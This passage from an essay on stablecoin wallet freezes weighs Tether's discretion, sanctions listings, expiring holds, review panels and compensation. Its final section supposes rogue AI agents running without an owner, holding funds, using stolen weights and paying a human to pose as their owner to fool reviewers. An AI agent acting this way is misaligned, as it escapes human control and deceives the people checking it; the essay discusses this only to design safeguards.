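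The 84% figure is a poor estimate of how much Iran relies on USDT. It describes wallets that governments chose to list, and governments have a good reason to list USDT wallets, because Tether can freeze them. The complaint about the period before 2024 is more convincing, because EMM Legal dates Tether's standing policy of freezing wallets on the US sanctions list to December 2023. That policy seems to work, since Bitquery found every listed address frozen.

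*Tether USDT aids Iran funding, Senate report says* (Shah, 2026) notes that Senate Democrats led the report. Blumenthal also used it to attack the Trump administration, pointing out that Cantor Fitzgerald, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used to run and his children now control, owns 5% of Tether. This connection doesn't show that anyone protected Tether, but it is a reason to have someone other than the current government review Tether's decisions.

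Tether told ICIJ that it "unequivocally condemns" illegal use of stablecoins and that it leads the industry in working with police. It has frozen far more than Circle has. But a victim like Mungekar needs an explanation of Tether's decision on a particular address, and neither its statement nor its record of freezes provides one.

Exchanges face the same complaint. Fortune (2026) mentions reports that Binance fired investigators who had warned its executives of more than $1 billion flowing to wallets linked to Iran. Binance said the dismissals had nothing to do with those findings.

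### Should companies have this discretion?

The case for letting companies act on their own judgment has three premises: courts are too slow, the companies know more than a judge would, and they can undo a mistake.

The Binance and Drift thefts make it hard to dispute that speed matters when starting a freeze. By the thirteenth month, however, there is no urgency, and a judge has had plenty of time to look at the evidence.

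Companies and their tracing partners know more than judges about where coins have gone, but less about why they were sent, and the reason often decides the matter. A payments company that handles $1.1 billion for its customers will have dealt with some bad customers, and tracing coins on the ledger can't show whether the company knew.

The weakest premise is that cut-offs can be reversed. Tether can remove an address from its blacklist with a single command, but that wouldn't give Conduit's staff their jobs back. Tether can't reverse a burn, though it can issue new tokens. A host that deletes a dropped customer's files may do permanent damage.

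Opponents of discretion argue that companies will make mistakes and favour some customers over others, and that nobody elected them. The earlier base-rate example, in which more than 99% of flagged customers were innocent, shows the risk of error. There is less evidence of favouritism. Tether released THORChain within a day and kept Conduit waiting for more than a year, but two cases with unknown reasons don't establish a pattern. Unless companies publish their reasons, though, outsiders would struggle to tell whether they were favouring some customers.

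Cloudflare's Matthew Prince raised the objection about himself that nobody had elected him. One reply is that nobody elects a bank's compliance staff either, and people who dislike Tether's terms can hold something else. That reply has some force for savers, but less for a business whose customers all pay in one of two stablecoins. The lack of review is a bigger problem than the lack of elections. A bank answers to a supervisor who can examine individual decisions, while Tether, which is based in El Salvador, has had much less of that supervision.

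None of this justifies taking the power away. It does suggest that a company's discretion should run out as its claim to urgency does, and some simple arithmetic shows how quickly that might be. Suppose an address holds *V* dollars, and *p* is the chance that the money is stolen and will leave unless the company holds it. If the owner is innocent, each day of the hold costs them *c* dollars. A hold of *t* days then does more good than harm on average if

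*t* < *pV* / ((1 − *p*)*c*).

With $10,000 at the address and a cost of $20 a day (both invented), the limits are as follows.

| Chance that the money is stolen | Longest hold that does more good than harm |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5 days |
| 10% | 56 days |
| 50% | 500 days |

A weak suspicion can therefore justify a freeze, but only if someone will settle the matter within days. Even a freeze that does good on balance imposes a loss on an innocent person to protect someone else, which is an argument for compensation.

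### Holds, panels, logs and immunity

A temporary hold lapses unless a court or agency confirms it, so the accuser has to act to keep it in place. The length of the hold would have mattered in both recent lawsuits. A ten-day hold on the Thai businessmen's money would have expired 102 days before the warrant. Under the stalled CLARITY Act, an issuer could have held the money for up to 180 days if an agency had asked in writing, long enough to last until the warrant. Conduit's money would have been released by March 2026 at the latest, unless a court had intervened.

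The drawback is that a guilty holder gets the money back if investigators are slow. Delays sometimes have mundane causes. In one Justice Department filing, officials said they had obtained a warrant for some USDT in January 2024 but failed to serve it on Tether within the 14 days allowed. If the deadline were short, investigators would need an easy way to ask a judge for more time.

An issuer could build the deadline into the token. At present, a Tether freeze lasts until someone at the company lifts it. If the blacklist stored an expiry date for each address, the program would start accepting transfers again on that date, even if no one at Tether acted.

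Court review is binding and public, but slow, and few people will go to court in New York over $600. An independent panel could be much cheaper. The domain name industry has used such panels since 1999. Anyone who registers a .com name has to accept that a small outside panel may rule on trademark complaints about it. A case usually takes about two months, and the loser can still go to court. A panel for frozen stablecoins would have to be faster, and it would need access to evidence that police prefer to keep secret.

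The Santa Clara Principles offer a model for how to treat people who are cut off. Civil liberties groups and academics published them in 2018 for social media companies. They ask a company to publish how many posts it removes and how many accounts it suspends, to tell each affected user which rule they broke and how the company found out, and to let the user appeal to people who took no part in the original decision. A 2021 revision also asks companies to disclose when a government prompted a removal.

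Most of this also applies to money and servers. Notice would have to come just after the freeze, since a thief with any warning would empty the address. An issuer's log could list each freeze with the general reason for it, the kind of body that requested it and the date it ends. Details could be delayed while an investigation is under way. The log should also include refused requests, so that outsiders could see how many victims asked for help and didn't get it.

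The Principles set no date by which a suspension must end and provide no compensation. A person can usually wait a few weeks to get a post back, but a company that can't pay its staff may not survive that long. The Principles are also voluntary, and a company that ignores them loses only some goodwill.

Protection from lawsuits could supply the missing incentive. The CLARITY Act would attach conditions to immunity, and Congress could also require the company to log the hold and offer an outside review. A company that followed the rules would be safe from lawsuits even if the hold turned out to be a mistake, while one that froze money for a year without explanation could still be sued. The customer would still bear the loss from an honest mistake, unless the company had to pay a fixed sum for each day of a wrongful hold.

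Of these remedies, the expiring hold probably does the most good for the least effort. It helps people who can't afford to appeal, and it works even if the company never explains its decision.

### When the flagged customer is an AI agent

Giving notice is awkward when the customer may be a program. The rest of this paragraph is inference. A host would normally email the contact on the account, but the agent might be reading that inbox. An issuer has no contact details for most holders, though it could publish a notice or send a small payment to the holder's address with a message attached. In both cases the company would do better to act first and send the notice immediately afterwards.

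An appeal would help to show whether the cut-off was justified. If a real company replies within the hour, identifies itself and accepts responsibility for the agent, that is strong evidence that the cut-off was a mistake, though not proof, because an agent could pay someone to pose as its owner. The reviewer could ask the supposed owner to demonstrate control, for example by stopping the agent's other copies for ten minutes and then restarting them. A hired front man would find this difficult without the agent's help, but the agent might give it, so the reviewer might also ask for contracts, tax records or the names of staff.

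The agent could not bring a case, because the law doesn't treat a program as a person, but other people might have claims to what it leaves behind. Victims would want back any money it had stolen. Customers would want refunds for work they had paid for but never received, and anyone who had lent it money in good faith might want repayment. A panel would have to hear from these people before the issuer burned any tokens.

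Far more often, the person who appeals would be running an ordinary business. A translation start-up, for example, might run its agents on 20 rented machines and keep $15,000 in USDC to pay for data. On a Friday evening, its host and Circle are both warned that the agents have no owner, and both cut the start-up off. It could probably prove within an hour that the agents are its own, if anyone were there to look at the proof. It most needs a reviewer who works weekends. It also needs the host to have stopped the machines without wiping them, so that it can start again where it left off.

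It might lose $1,000 in sales over a weekend. If the companies had to pay that to everyone they wrongly cut off, the detector in the base-rate example would cost them $10 million for about 10,000 innocent customers, or roughly $105,000 for each rogue agent it caught. If a report of stolen weights had narrowed the search to 1,000 customers, they would cut off about one innocent customer for each agent caught, and would pay about $1,000 per agent. Companies that had to pay would have a good reason to wait for a lead like that, unless the agent was doing serious harm in the meantime.
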